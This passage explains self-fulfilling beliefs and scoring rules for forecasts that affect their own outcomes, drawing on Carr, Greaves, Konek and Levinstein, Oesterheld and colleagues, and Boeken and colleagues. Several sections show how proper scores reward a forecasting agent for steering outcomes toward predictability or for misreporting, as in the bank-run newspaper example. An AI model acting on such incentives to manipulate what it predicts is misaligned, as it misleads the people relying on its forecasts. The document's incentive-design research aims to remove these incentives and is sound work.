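The evidential and causal versions would disagree if Bob's confidence were only a symptom of how strong his legs are. Suppose that on mornings when his legs are strong, he feels certain of success and clears the chasm, and on mornings when they are weak, he feels certain of failure and falls short. The evidential version still favors certainty, because whenever Bob is certain, he is right. The causal version favors a credence of 1/2 if he thinks strong and weak mornings are equally likely, because becoming certain would not change whether he clears the chasm.

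In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr goes through the causal reasoning with an example close to Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. For simplicity, suppose you can adopt only 0, 0.5 or 1. You would succeed if you adopted 1 and fail if you adopted 0, so both extremes would be perfectly accurate. We don't know whether you would succeed if you adopted 0.5, but that credence would be some distance from the truth either way. It is therefore worse than both extremes in every possible case, and there is no need to estimate how likely each case is.

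The proofs about the laws of probability and conditionalization use a different calculation. They use a person's present credences to calculate the expected inaccuracy of the alternatives, ignoring any effect of adopting them. If Bob's credence is 0.3, the expected inaccuracy of a credence y is 0.21 + (y - 0.3)², which is lowest at y = 0.3. Whatever credence Bob has, that credence has the lowest expected inaccuracy when calculated this way. The dispute about Leap is largely about whether to judge rationality by this calculation or by one that includes the effects of believing.

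### Should Bob be certain?

Greaves describes feeling torn between favoring extreme credences and allowing any credence. Only an extreme credence would match the truth perfectly, but any credence would match the chance. Carr reads her as favoring the extremes.

If Bob's aim is accuracy, it is hard to see why he should settle for a credence of 0.5, since he knows that 0 or 1 would make him perfectly accurate and 0.5 would not. But accuracy gives him no reason to choose 1 over 0, because being certain that he will fall would be just as accurate. He presumably wants to reach the other side, which is a practical reason to prefer 1.

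Carr gives three reasons to think that the evidence permits a middle credence:

- You might have good evidence that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in such situations. It could come from watching yourself in the past, or from neuroscientists who have scanned your brain. It would be surprising if rationality required you to ignore it.
- Learning that your chance will equal your credence tells you nothing in favor of success or failure. A credence of 0.5 seems at least a permissible response to such symmetrical evidence.
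- It would be odd for one body of evidence to support certainty of success and also certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

Greaves's best-known case against treating accuracy as a goal involves what she calls an "epistemic bribe". Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each will come out to play with chance 1 - 0.5x, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that this child is there, each of the ten will come out with chance 1/2. Her best credence about each is then 1/2, for a total inaccuracy of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can make herself certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will. Her total inaccuracy is then only 1, which comes entirely from her false belief about the child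 in front of her.

The exact numbers depend on the Brier score, but Konek and Levinstein note that one can construct a similar bribe for any measure of accuracy. The gain in accuracy can also come later. Marxen's *Epistemic Utility Theory’s Difficult Future* describes Tamara, a particle physicist who has compelling evidence from the police that her son committed a horrific crime. If she believes it, despair will prevent her from writing a grant proposal that would probably let her answer a vast range of research questions. Disbelieving the police could make her beliefs far more accurate over her lifetime, but it would not be a rational response to their evidence.

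Bob, however, can become certain without denying anything he has evidence for, so bribes do not settle what he should believe. Marxen discusses a proposal by Joyce on which more accurate credences make yours irrational only if they would still look best to you once you had adopted them. Emily's bribed credences fail this test, because after adopting them she would still have conclusive evidence of the child in front of her. Certainty of success would pass it, because once Bob was certain he would have no reason to change his mind.

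Another defense, from Richard Pettigrew, accepts that Emily should take the bribe. In Marxen's account, Pettigrew argues that we judge otherwise because we rely on the rule of thumb that credences should fit the evidence. The rule is easy to use and nearly always gives the right answer, so we should not worry if it fails in a case involving mind-reading children.

Marxen replies that self-fulfilling credences are common. For example, Sony has to take a course on mathematical proofs, which will go well only if he does some unpleasant preparation. Whenever he is highly confident that something will go badly, he can't make himself prepare for it. In the past he has avoided this pessimism about half the time, so a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly seems right. Its expected inaccuracy is 0.25. But if he became certain that he would do badly, he would almost certainly be right, and his expected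 inaccuracy would be close to 0. Aiming for accuracy would therefore require him to give up hope of doing well and to be certain of the consequences, such as a lower grade average and frustrated parents.

The example works only if Sony might still become pessimistic later despite having a credence of 0.5 now. If that credence permanently protected him from pessimism, he would have evidence that he was going to do well, and 0.5 would be too high. With that condition, the example is stronger than Leap because Sony has a record that supports 0.5, while Bob's evidence doesn't support any particular credence, so it is hard to say that an extreme one is wrong. Joyce's proposal gives the wrong answer here too, because if Sony were almost certain he would do badly, he would have no reason to change his mind.

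Marxen lists many more cases like this. A basketball player makes about 30% of her open shots, but if she is sure she will miss, she changes her mechanics and does miss. Someone who may or may not use a new toothbrush again would throw it away if he were sure he wouldn't use it. These people don't seem irrational when they stay unsure. If the rule of thumb is wrong in all these cases, Pettigrew can no longer dismiss its failures as rare.

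### Judging the belief or the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein try to keep accuracy as the standard without telling anyone to take a bribe. They distinguish *having* a credence from the *act* of adopting it. We judge acts by their consequences, so if Emily cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is her best act. They consider this a practical judgment, like deciding whether to build the Large Hadron Collider because it would improve physicists' beliefs. They think we should judge a belief by how well it fits the world, and by that standard Emily's belief that the child isn't there is a bad one.

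They turn this into a test, by which a credence is irrational if the person who has it prefers another one, or ought to given her evidence, including what she knows about her own credence and its effects. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.3 that she will get the promotion. She knows her chance is therefore 0.7, so she ought to think 0.7 would be more accurate. But if she moved to 0.7, her chance would fall to 0.3. A credence of 1/2 is the only one that gives her no reason to prefer another. Bob passes the test with any credence, because his chance always equals his credence. They conclude that Bob may rationally have any credence from 0 to 1, while Alice must have 1/2.

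In some cases no credence passes. Konek and Levinstein describe a version of Promotion in which Alice is certain to get the job if her credence is below 1/2 and certain not to get it otherwise. If her credence is below 1/2, she ought to prefer a credence of 1, and otherwise she ought to prefer a credence of 0. They accept that Alice is irrational whatever she believes, and blame her situation rather than their theory. The epidemic warning had the same sudden jump in probability, which left the forecaster with no accurate report.

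An obvious objection to Konek and Levinstein's test is that it often leaves people less accurate than they could be. They answer with an analogy. You could make sure that your partner gets exactly what she wants by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. You would do better to find out what she wants and buy that, even if you sometimes guess wrong. Konek and Levinstein think that beliefs should fit the world in the same way that the present should fit her wishes.

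Marxen doubts that this fits with accuracy as a goal. Suppose a car trader is choosing between a used car and a new one with the same market value, but the new car will lose value as soon as he buys it. A car's value doesn't depend on how it came to have its price, but a trader who wants a valuable car should still consider how buying it will change the price. Similarly, if rational belief aims at accurate credences, a rational person should consider how adopting a credence would affect its accuracy.

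The present and the car support different conclusions because the giver and the trader have different aims. The trader only wants to own something valuable, whereas a good present has to match wishes that the giver did not create. Belief seems more like the present, which is why Emily's bribe looks like cheating. But anyone who accepts this comparison adds to the aim of accuracy a requirement that a belief must come to match the facts in the right way.

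### Following the evidence

Carr thinks the addition replaces the aim altogether. In the handstand case, you know that a credence of 1 would be perfectly accurate if you adopted it. If your present credence is 0.5, the calculation that ignores the effects of believing gives a credence of 1 an expected inaccuracy of 0.5. Carr argues that this cannot be the expected inaccuracy of actually having that credence, which you know would be zero. The calculation compares credences as mathematical objects, including in situations where nobody has them. She still prefers its results, since it permits middle credences and supports conditionalization, but she thinks philosophers need some other justification for it. In her view, a rational person follows the evidence and does not choose beliefs for the accuracy they would bring about.

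This gives a stricter answer than Konek and Levinstein's. Suppose that before you met the yoga teacher, your credence that you would do the handstand was 0.5, given that your chance of doing it would equal your credence. When she tells you that it will, conditionalization requires a credence of 0.5. If you moved to 0.9 instead, you would pass Konek and Levinstein's test, because your chance would also be 0.9, but nothing you learned would have justified the move.

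Measuring a credence by its distance from the chance instead of the truth does not help either. In Carr's example, a credence of 0.79 will make the chance exactly 0.79, but any other credence will make the chance 0.5 higher or lower than that credence. Carr denies that the evidence supports 0.79 just because it is the only credence that would match the chance. Her example also counts against Konek and Levinstein, whose test would allow only 0.79. They could reply that Alice's 1/2 is rational for the same reason as 0.79, so anyone who rejects 0.79 has to explain what makes 1/2 different.

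Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate a credence from the change that led to it. Once Sony is almost certain that he will do badly, and knows how pessimism affects his performance, his evidence supports expecting to do badly. But he had no good reason to become so pessimistic. Konek and Levinstein's test seems right for a credence that someone already has, and Carr's demand for evidence seems right for the move to a new one.

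### An agent that chooses its odds directly

An agent that always randomizes with the probabilities it states has the same response function as Bob, f(x) = x, so the calculation in Leap applies to it too. If it believes the probabilities it has chosen, its credence matches the chance. Its expected inaccuracy is lowest when it always goes Left or always goes Right, so an agent paid according to its Brier score would have an incentive to do one or the other.

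But Bob's credence changes his chance by changing how well he jumps, whereas the agent's chance depends on its cutoff. Before it chose, the agent that thought it equally likely to say 30% or 80% had a credence of 0.55 in going Left. If Bob had that credence, his chance would be 0.55, but the agent's chance will be 0.3 or 0.8. The agent can also be wrong about its chance, for instance if its randomizer is faulty, while Bob's credence and chance can never differ.

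The agent is in an easier position than Bob, who has to form a credence when only that credence will settle his chance. Carr acknowledges, as do Konek and Levinstein, that people don't usually choose their credences at will. The agent can choose its cutoff first and use that decision as evidence. Once it has fixed the cutoff at 0.3, the uniquely best credence is 0.3, just as it would be for a 0.3 chance of rain. The evidential and causal versions now agree, because the credence no longer has any bearing on the draw. Carr's objection to unsupported changes doesn't apply, because the agent moved from 0.55 to 0.3 on learning what it had decided.

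For this agent, then, Velleman's freedom to affirm any of several incompatible propositions is mainly a freedom to choose among cutoffs. If it cared only about accuracy, it would choose 0 or 1. But choosing a cutoff is an act, and by Konek and Levinstein's reasoning, wanting to be accurate is only one of the practical reasons for choosing one. An agent that needs to be unpredictable can accept an expected inaccuracy of 0.21 without any fault in its beliefs.

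If a machine's report automatically set its odds, and it always reported its credence, the machine would be closer to Bob. It would have no separate cutoff to choose, and its credence would directly produce the chance. The dispute about which credences are rational in Leap would then fully apply to the machine.

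## What a proper scoring rule rewards when the agent also sets the odds

Suppose a scorer rewards the agent at the fork using a strictly proper scoring rule, and the agent doesn't otherwise care which way it goes. The agent chooses a probability q of going Left and a probability p to report. For any q, its best report is p = q, just as a forecaster should report 0.3 for a 0.3 chance of rain. Reporting q accurately earns G(q) on average, so the agent does best by choosing the q that maximizes G.

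For a strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex, so it lies below the straight line between any two of its points. If we take the two ends of the curve, this means that for any q strictly between 0 and 1,

G(q) < (1 - q)G(0) + qG(1).

The right-hand side is an average of G(0) and G(1), so it cannot exceed the larger of them. At least one of the two certain choices, Left or Right, therefore has a higher expected score than any mixture. A strictly proper rule gives the agent a reason to report accurately, but also a reason to stop randomizing.

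For the Brier score, G(q) = -q(1 - q). For the logarithmic score, G(q) = q ln q + (1 - q) ln(1 - q), which is 0 at q = 0 and q = 1.

| Probability of going Left, accurately reported | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | -0.09 | -0.33 |
| 0.3 | -0.21 | -0.61 |
| 0.5 | -0.25 | -0.69 |
| 0.9 | -0.09 | -0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under both of these scores, the two certain actions tie. The scorer can break the tie by adding a fixed bonus b whenever the agent goes Left. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so the rule stays strictly proper, and G rises by bq. With the Brier score and a bonus of 1, G(q) = q², and the agent will always go Left. Because bq is linear in q, G remains strictly convex for any such bonus, so a mixture still never maximizes it.

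Scorers sometimes have a good reason to make the scoring rule favor one outcome. A company's internal prediction market on whether a product will launch successfully may reward employees for sabotaging it, and Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) characterize the proper scoring rules that don't encourage such undesirable actions. With the bonus of 1, raising the probability of Left never lowers the expected score of an accurate report, so if Right is the sabotage, the agent can't raise its expected score by planning it.

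The agent still has an incentive to be certain after it has reported. If it has reported a 30% chance of Left, the Brier score gives it -0.49 for going Left and -0.09 for going Right. An agent that cares only about its score will go Right whatever random number it draws, which makes its report false. It would have scored higher still by reporting 0. The score for Left minus the score for Right equals the slope of G at the reported probability p, which is 2p - 1 for the Brier score. The slope is zero only at p = 0.5, where G is lowest, so the only mixture such an agent would be willing to carry out after reporting it is the one with the worst expected score.

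### The photographer and the rain

Most agents care what they do, apart from any score. In the model by Oka and colleagues, a worker's *gross utility* is the value to her of each action in each scenario, such as each kind of weather. She is risk-neutral, and when she declares her odds, she knows how her declaration and her action will determine her reward. The next day she learns the scenario and takes the action with the highest sum of gross utility and reward.

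Their definition of a *self-fulfilling* declaration is stricter than f(p) = p. It requires a strategy that produces the declared odds and that the worker has no reason to depart from in any scenario, even after she has seen the weather. If she declares odds based on flipping a coin but will no longer want to flip it tomorrow, her declaration is not self-fulfilling.

Their first theorem states that if the reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, the declaration that maximizes a worker's expected total is self-fulfilling, whatever her preferences. If her best plan produced odds different from the ones she declared, she could keep the plan and declare its real odds. Her gross utility would stay the same and her expected reward would rise, so her original choice couldn't have been the best. Similarly, if another action would give her a higher total in some weather, she could raise her expected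 total by writing that action into her plan.

Conversely, the second theorem shows that under any reward rule that isn't strictly proper, some worker has a best declaration that isn't self-fulfilling. Under such a rule, there are some odds for which a false declaration pays at least as well as the true one. Oka and colleagues construct a worker who acts with exactly those odds. She faces scenarios that occur with those probabilities, and each makes a different action so valuable to her that no reward could change her mind. Her declaration can't affect what she does, just as a forecaster's can't affect the weather, so she can declare the wrong odds at no loss.

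They also prove that a worker never needs to flip a coin, even though a coin would let her make a different declaration. Once she has made a declaration, each action has a definite total value in each kind of weather, and a coin flip only averages two of these values. She can therefore replace the flip in any plan with whichever action is worth more, given what she declared, and lose nothing. If her declaration no longer matches her plan, she can correct it and gain. So she only has to compare plans that assign one definite action to each kind of weather, and with two actions and three kinds of weather there are eight of these.

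The worker who has to photograph a place by day or by night has these gross utilities:

| | Sunny (0.7) | Cloudy (0.2) | Rainy (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Her client uses the *spherical score*, another strictly proper rule. The score is the probability she declared for the action she took, divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of all her declared probabilities, and multiplied by a scale that sets the highest possible reward. The next table gives her expected totals for three plans when she declares their odds accurately.

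| Plan | Probability of day | Expected gross utility | Total at scale 5 | Total at scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day if sunny, coin if cloudy, night if rainy | 0.8 | 8.8 | 12.92 | 17.05 |
| Day if sunny or cloudy, night if rainy | 0.9 | 8.8 | 13.33 | 17.86 |
| Always day | 1 | 8.0 | 13.00 | 18.00 |

At scale 5, her best declaration is 0.9 for day and 0.1 for night. She has stopped using the coin, and she loses nothing by this because she likes day and night equally when it is cloudy. The 0.1 for night is the probability of rain, so the client learns something about the weather and how she responds to it.

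At scale 10, she declares 1 and 0 and works by day even in the rain. On a rainy day she gives up a gross utility of 8 for a reward of 10, so her expected gross utility falls from 8.8 to 8. Her behavior changes at a scale of about 8.5. Oka and colleagues accept this kind of loss in exchange for a self-fulfilling declaration, since only strictly proper rules guarantee one, and they note that the loss can't exceed the highest possible reward. The client now gets a perfect forecast, but does so by paying the worker to ignore the weather.

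The same narrowing appeared in simulations with randomly generated preferences, eight actions and four scenarios. As the reward increased, the workers gave a positive probability to fewer actions. Oka and colleagues attribute this to the convexity of proper scores.

A worker with many actions and scenarios may be unable to compare every plan. Oka and colleagues propose a shortcut. She starts with any declaration, finds her best action in each scenario, declares the resulting odds, and repeats until nothing changes. They prove that the process always stops at a self-fulfilling declaration. In tests with four to eight actions and as many scenarios, it took about two rounds on average and reached more than 92% of the best possible expected utility. But the final declaration can depend on the first. If the photographer's reward had a scale of 8.2, declarations of 0.9 and 1 for day would both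 be self-fulfilling. If she started from 1, she would stay there, although 0.9 would give her a slightly higher total.

### When an agent wants the odds themselves

The photographer gains nothing by flipping a coin because she is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If going Left is worth u to such an agent and going Right is worth v, going Left with probability q is worth qu + (1 - q)v, which is never more than the larger of u and v. If u and v are equal, the agent may flip a coin, but even a small Brier payment will make it prefer to take one action with certainty.

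An agent can strictly prefer "30% Left" only if the value of those odds differs from the weighted average of the values of always and never choosing Left. For example, an inspector might patrol one of two roads, where drivers know the odds and speed wherever they don't expect a patrol. Patrolling the left road 30% of the time changes how people drive on both roads, so its value isn't an average of the values of always and never patrolling there.

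A simple model shows what a proper score does to an agent like this. Let t be the agent's preferred probability of going Left, and suppose it loses c(q - t)² by using q instead. A scorer pays it a times the Brier score. Since its best report is accurate, its expected total is

-c(q - t)² - aq(1 - q).

The agent's preference makes this curve bend downwards from a peak, and the score makes it bend upwards towards the ends. If a is less than c, the preference is stronger, and setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at

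q = (2ct - a) / (2(c - a)),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With t = 0.3 and c = 1, the agent chooses the following odds.

| Payment scale a | Odds chosen and reported | Loss from reporting 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.006 |

At a payment scale of 0.2, the agent reports a 25% chance of going Left and goes Left 25% of the time. The report would look accurate over any number of trips, but without the payment the agent would have gone Left 30% of the time. At a scale of 0.6, the agent never goes Left.

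The scorer can reduce the distortion by paying less, but this also reduces what the agent loses by misreporting. A very small payment is enough to get an honest report if the agent responds to any gain. It may not be enough if the agent finds working out its odds tiresome or has a reason to mislead the scorer.

An agent whose preferred probability is exactly 0.5 is an exception. The Brier curve is flat there, so the agent stays at 0.5 for any payment scale a below c. At a = c, its preference and the score cancel out, and it is indifferent among all probabilities. When a is above c, it jumps to 0 or 1. A scorer who tested only agents of this kind could therefore miss the distortion until the payment scale was large enough to push them all the way to 0 or 1.

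### A preference among accurate reports

The bank run example in Oesterheld and colleagues' paper has three accurate reports, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, the reports of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected score of -0.09, while 0.6 has -0.24. But a newspaper paid by its Brier score would do better to report that a run is certain. The actual probability would then be 0.946, for an expected score of -0.054. The newspaper loses less from the small error than it gains from making depositors more predictable.

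Under any strictly proper rule, an inaccurate report can have a higher expected score than the only accurate one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this by starting from the case where every report comes true, as when an agent forecasts its own randomized action. Take any probability strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.3. The expected score of an accurate report is a strictly convex function of the probability, so some other probability scores higher than 0.3. Now suppose the forecaster's influence is slightly weaker, so that any report other than 0.3 produces a probability a little closer to 0.3 than the report itself. Only a report of 0.3 is now accurate, but the higher-scoring report is still nearly accurate, and its advantage outweighs the penalty for its small error. For example, if the actual probability moves nine tenths of the way from 0.3 to the report, a report of 0 produces a probability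 of 0.03. Its expected Brier score is -0.03, compared with -0.21 for an accurate report of 0.3.

Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a better choice of scoring rule could keep the error small. When a report strictly between 0 and 1 is the best one available, any small change must lose as much in accuracy as it gains in predictability. For two outcomes, this gives

p - f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p),

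where f′ is the slope of the response function, G′ is the slope of the honest-report curve and G″ is its curvature. The scorer can't change f, but can choose a curve whose slope is always small compared with its curvature. An exponential curve, G(p) = e^(Kp), has a ratio of 1/K everywhere. If the slope of f never exceeds 1 in size, choosing K = 20 keeps the error to at most 0.05, and choosing K = 100 keeps it to at most 0.01.

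An exponential rule penalizes some errors far more heavily than others. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to the curvature. With K = 20, the penalty is about 28 times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2, and with K = 100 it is about 17 million times as large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks. They remark that nobody could realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars for forecasts near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given steepness.

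Even if we ignore the impractical stakes, the exponential rule rewards the highest accurate report most, because e^(Kp) rises with p. The newspaper would do best by printing a number near 0.9, which would help cause a run. The mirror-image rule, with G(p) = e^(K(1 - p)), would reward a number near 0.1 most. No strictly proper rule would make 0.6 the best of the three, because a strictly convex curve is always highest at the largest or smallest of a set of points.

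Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as a possible danger, since the forecaster has a strong incentive besides honesty, even though the two are compatible. Depositors might be glad if the scorer chose the rule that favors 0.1, but the scorer has to know in advance which end is good, and in the paper's setting the scorer doesn't know how the world responds to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss training methods that avoid the preference by treating q as fixed while adjusting the report. For an agent drawing its own turn, every number is an accurate report, so the highest and lowest accurate reports are 1 and 0.

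### Why one draw cannot give a neutral score

An ideal score for self-forecasts would be strictly proper and also *neutral*, meaning that every accurate report has the same expected score k. The agent would then lose by misreporting but would have no reason to change its odds. No such score exists if the score depends only on the report and a single draw of the action. Every strictly proper rule has a strictly convex G, but neutrality makes G constant and therefore not strictly convex.

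We can also prove this without using the geometry. Suppose a score had both properties, and consider an agent that reports 0.5. With only one draw, its expected payment is a straight line in q, so

S(0.5, 0.5) = ½S(0.5, 0.2) + ½S(0.5, 0.8).

If the agent goes Left with probability 0.2, strict properness requires it to earn less by reporting 0.5 than by reporting 0.2, which earns k. So S(0.5, 0.2) is less than k, and for the same reason, so is S(0.5, 0.8). The accurate report of 0.5 therefore also earns less than k, which contradicts neutrality. The same argument works for any two odds and a point between them.

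The proof depends on the expected payment being linear in q, so it need not apply to a score based on two independent draws, whose expected payment can include a q² term.

Giving up strictness, so that a misreport could tie with an accurate report but not beat it, would hardly help. For any report p strictly between 0 and 1, the expected payment is a straight line in q that can never rise above k but must equal k at q = p. Only a level line fits, so the agent must receive k whether it goes Left or Right. A neutral proper score can therefore pay less than k only to an agent that claimed to be certain and turned out wrong, and it pays every other agent exactly k.

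Giving up properness instead allows payments that favor no particular mixture among accurate reports, but these payments reward misreporting. Suppose the agent reports a probability p of going Left, and the scorer charges it 1/p if it goes Left and 1/(1 - p) if it goes Right. An agent that mixes at any odds and reports them accurately pays 2 on average. But an agent that goes Left with probability 0.3 would pay only about 1.92 on average by reporting 0.4, and it could reduce the charge to about 1.01 by reporting 0.01 and always going Right.

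### Impossibility when other people respond

Boeken and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for a wider class of problems, in which a forecast influences an intermediate step, such as a policy or a choice of route, that in turn influences the outcome. They consider forecasts that give a separate probability of the outcome for each possible intermediate step. If the forecast affects the outcome only through that step, each of these probabilities has a correct value that the forecast cannot change. The forecaster who warns of an epidemic, for instance, can be correct by predicting many cases without social distancing and few with it.

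Ordinary proper scores can still reward a false forecast. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a decision maker chooses between two actions that succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and takes the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads her to the better action and gets an expected Brier score of -0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the better action a probability of 0.2, she takes the other one, so the false forecast is never tested. The forecast for the action she takes is correct, and the expected score rises to about -0.19.

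The theorem covers any scoring rule under which an incorrect forecast of one event can score higher than a correct forecast of another event that is harder to predict. Boeken and colleagues construct a world in which the easier event comes up only after that mistake. A forecaster that maximizes its expected score will make the mistake, even though a correct forecast was available.

At the fork, however, the agent controls its odds directly, so it can make the outcome as predictable as possible and still report it accurately. Both failures nevertheless arise because an accurate forecast of a predictable event earns more than an accurate forecast of an unpredictable one. If every accurate forecast earned the same, no incorrect forecast could earn more than a correct one, and the conditions of the theorem could not hold. The theorem shows that this difference in reward leads to false reports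 when others react to the forecast, while the convexity result shows that it changes the action when the forecaster is the one who acts.

Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes the same conflict between a decision maker and an expert, who gains by steering her towards more predictable actions. His solution is a zero-sum contest among several experts. Something similar could work at the fork if a rival forecaster knew the agent's odds. The agent's score would be its Brier score minus the rival's. If the rival reports q, the unpredictability of the draw cancels out, and the agent's expected score is -(p - q)², which favors no particular odds. This doesn't contradict the proof about single draws, because the rival's report supplies information about q that the draw doesn't. But the agent would also gain whenever the rival was wrong, so it would have a reason to conceal its odds or change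 them at the last moment.

### A flat fee and an audit

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* tries to correct the incentive with audits. An audit may catch an expert who reports something other than the event's starting probability, and larger discrepancies are more likely to be caught. The paper considers both "drift", in which the probability moves from its starting value towards the forecast, and "reversion", in which an extreme forecast moves the probability towards one half. For example, a prediction of certain victory may persuade a candidate's supporters to stay at home.

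For scoring rules that treat the two outcomes alike, the paper proves that in both models, adding an audit to a strictly proper score does not make it optimal to report the starting probability, however large the fine, unless that probability is 0, one half or 1. For a tiny misreport, the expected fine is roughly proportional to the square of the misreport, whereas the gain from changing the event's probability is roughly proportional to the misreport itself, so a small enough misreport gains more than the expected fine.

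Higher fines bring the expert's best forecast closer to the starting probability. Suppose the starting probability is 0.3 and drift moves it a quarter of the way to the forecast. Under the Brier score without audits, the expert's best forecast is 0.2, which lowers the actual probability to 0.275. If the expected fine equals the squared difference between the forecast and the starting probability, the best forecast is about 0.267. If the fine is ten times as large, it is about 0.295.

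When the probability moves all the way to the forecast, as it does for the agent's own draw, the fine has the same mathematical form as the loss c(q - t)² of an agent with a preferred mixture, with the starting probability in place of t. The score therefore distorts the fine's effect in the same way. With a Brier payment at scale 1, a starting probability of 0.3 and a fine of twice the squared discrepancy, the agent reports 0.1 and goes Left with that probability.

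The paper proposes replacing the proper score with a constant fee, minus the expected fine from the audit. Because the fee doesn't depend on the report, the expert does best by minimizing the expected fine, which means reporting the starting probability. The paper compares this to paying a human expert a salary. It acknowledges that the audit requires some knowledge of the probability the expert was supposed to supply, and that it isn't clear how to impose such a fine on an algorithmic system.

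When an agent forecasts its own action, the effect of the fee and the fine depends on what the auditor compares the report with. Comparing it with the starting probability would hold the agent to its prior disposition. But the matcher has no starting probability, and a planner that changed its mind before reporting would be fined even if it kept to its new odds.

If the auditor instead compares the reported probability p with the probability q that the agent actually uses, a fee minus c(p - q)² gives a neutral score, which a single draw cannot provide. An agent that uses the odds it reported earns the full fee, whatever those odds are. But the auditor needs evidence about q. If the agent uses an outside randomizer, the auditor might inspect the cutoff and check that the agent obeyed the draw. The auditor needs to observe more than one turn if it can see only which way the agent turned.

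## Scoring the match between stated and actual odds with repeated draws

If an agent says "30% Left" and then goes Left, that shows only that the odds of Left were above zero. They could have been 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. A scorer can learn more if the agent repeats the choice independently at the same odds, and two draws are enough for a neutral score.

The ideal score is -(p - q)², which is zero when the stated probability p equals the actual probability q and negative otherwise. This expands to -p² + 2pq - q². The scorer knows p from the report but has to estimate the two terms that contain q. Let x be 1 if the agent goes Left and 0 if it goes Right. The average of x is q, so the scorer can replace q with x in the middle term. Replacing q² with x² in the last term doesn't work, because x² always equals x and so also averages q. No other formula based on one draw works either, because its average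 is always a straight line in q, which is the same reason a neutral single-draw score was ruled out.

If the agent makes two independent draws at the same odds, x₁ and x₂, it goes Left both times with probability q², so the product x₁x₂ averages q². The sum x₁ + x₂ averages 2q. Putting these into the formula gives the *two-draw score*:

-(p - x₁)(p - x₂).

The table shows the scores an agent can receive after saying "30% Left", and how often it receives each one if it draws Left with probability 0.3 or flips a fair coin instead.

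| Two draws | Payment | Probability if q = 0.3 | Probability if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left both times | -0.49 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| One of each | +0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Right both times | -0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Average payment | | 0 | -0.04 |

An agent that says 80% and draws at 0.8 also averages zero, as does any other agent that draws at its stated odds.

The two-draw score equals the average Brier score of the two draws, plus a bonus of one half if they differ. Two draws at odds q differ with probability 2q(1 - q), so the bonus averages q(1 - q), which is the amount the Brier score deducts for unpredictability.

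In the earlier model, an agent preferred to go Left with probability 0.3, but a Brier payment at a scale of 0.6 made it stop going Left. Under the two-draw score, its best plan at any payment scale is to go Left with probability 0.3 and report 0.3. The scorer can therefore raise the penalty for misreporting as high as they like without changing what the agent does.

The agent also loses its incentive to ignore the random number once it has reported. Going Left instead of Right on one draw changes the expected payment by p - r, where r is the probability of Left on the other draw. If r = p, the agent's expected payment is the same whether it follows the random number or overrides it, so a slight preference for Right would pull its odds of Left slightly below the ones it reported.

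Only the average payment is neutral. The payment for an accurate report has a standard deviation of p(1 - p), which is 0.21 at 30% and zero at 0% or 100%, so a risk-averse agent would still lean towards 0% or 100% unless the scorer corrected for its risk aversion.

### Two routes to the same formula

Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017) study what a scorer can learn by judging one report against several independent observations in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*. Their first example is variance, which for the agent's draw is q(1 - q). A single-draw score cannot elicit it. Odds of 0.2 and 0.8 both have a variance of 0.16, and because the average payment for each answer is linear in q, a score that made 0.16 the best answer at both odds would also make it the best answer at 0.5, where the variance is 0.25. With two draws, x₁ and x₂, the average of ½(x₁ - x₂)² is exactly the variance,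 so the scorer can ask for the variance and penalize the squared distance between the answer and ½(x₁ - x₂)². The same expression is the bonus that turns the Brier score into the two-draw score.

They also prove, more generally, that one independent draw per factor is enough to estimate a product of averages. The squared error (p - q)² has no product of averages larger than q × q, so two draws are enough to estimate it.

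The idea for their paper came partly from earlier work on flipping a coin twice to learn how confident someone is about its bias. Confidence affects the two-draw score too. Suppose an agent's randomizer is equally likely to be set to odds of 0.2 or 0.4, and the agent can't tell which. Its best report is 0.3, but it still loses 0.01 on average because the report is off by 0.1 either way. The score doesn't favor any known odds over others, but it gives the agent a reason to prefer known odds to odds it is unsure of.

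Boeken and colleagues reach the same formula by studying forecasts that influence their own outcomes. The *divergence* is the expected score of stating the probability that a forecast has produced, minus the expected score of the forecast itself. For the Brier score, this is (p - q)². By their fifth theorem, scoring by the divergence is proper if an accurate forecast exists. The divergence is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only for forecasts that are accurate wherever outcomes can test them. A corollary is that the scorer can use any unbiased estimate of the divergence, meaning one that is right on average, and give the forecaster the same incentive, however small the sample or noisy the estimate.

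For an outcome with two possible values, their estimate works as follows. Suppose the agent reports p and draws n times, and a share m of the draws are Left. The estimated divergence is

(m - p)² - m(1 - m)/(n - 1).

If the forecast covers several situations, the scorer calculates the estimate for each one and averages the results, giving more weight to situations that came up more often. Each situation needs at least two draws. With one situation and n = 2, the estimate is (1 - p)² for two Lefts, p² for two Rights and -p(1 - p) for one of each, which is the two-draw score with its sign reversed. With more draws, the estimate is the average of these values over all pairs of draws.

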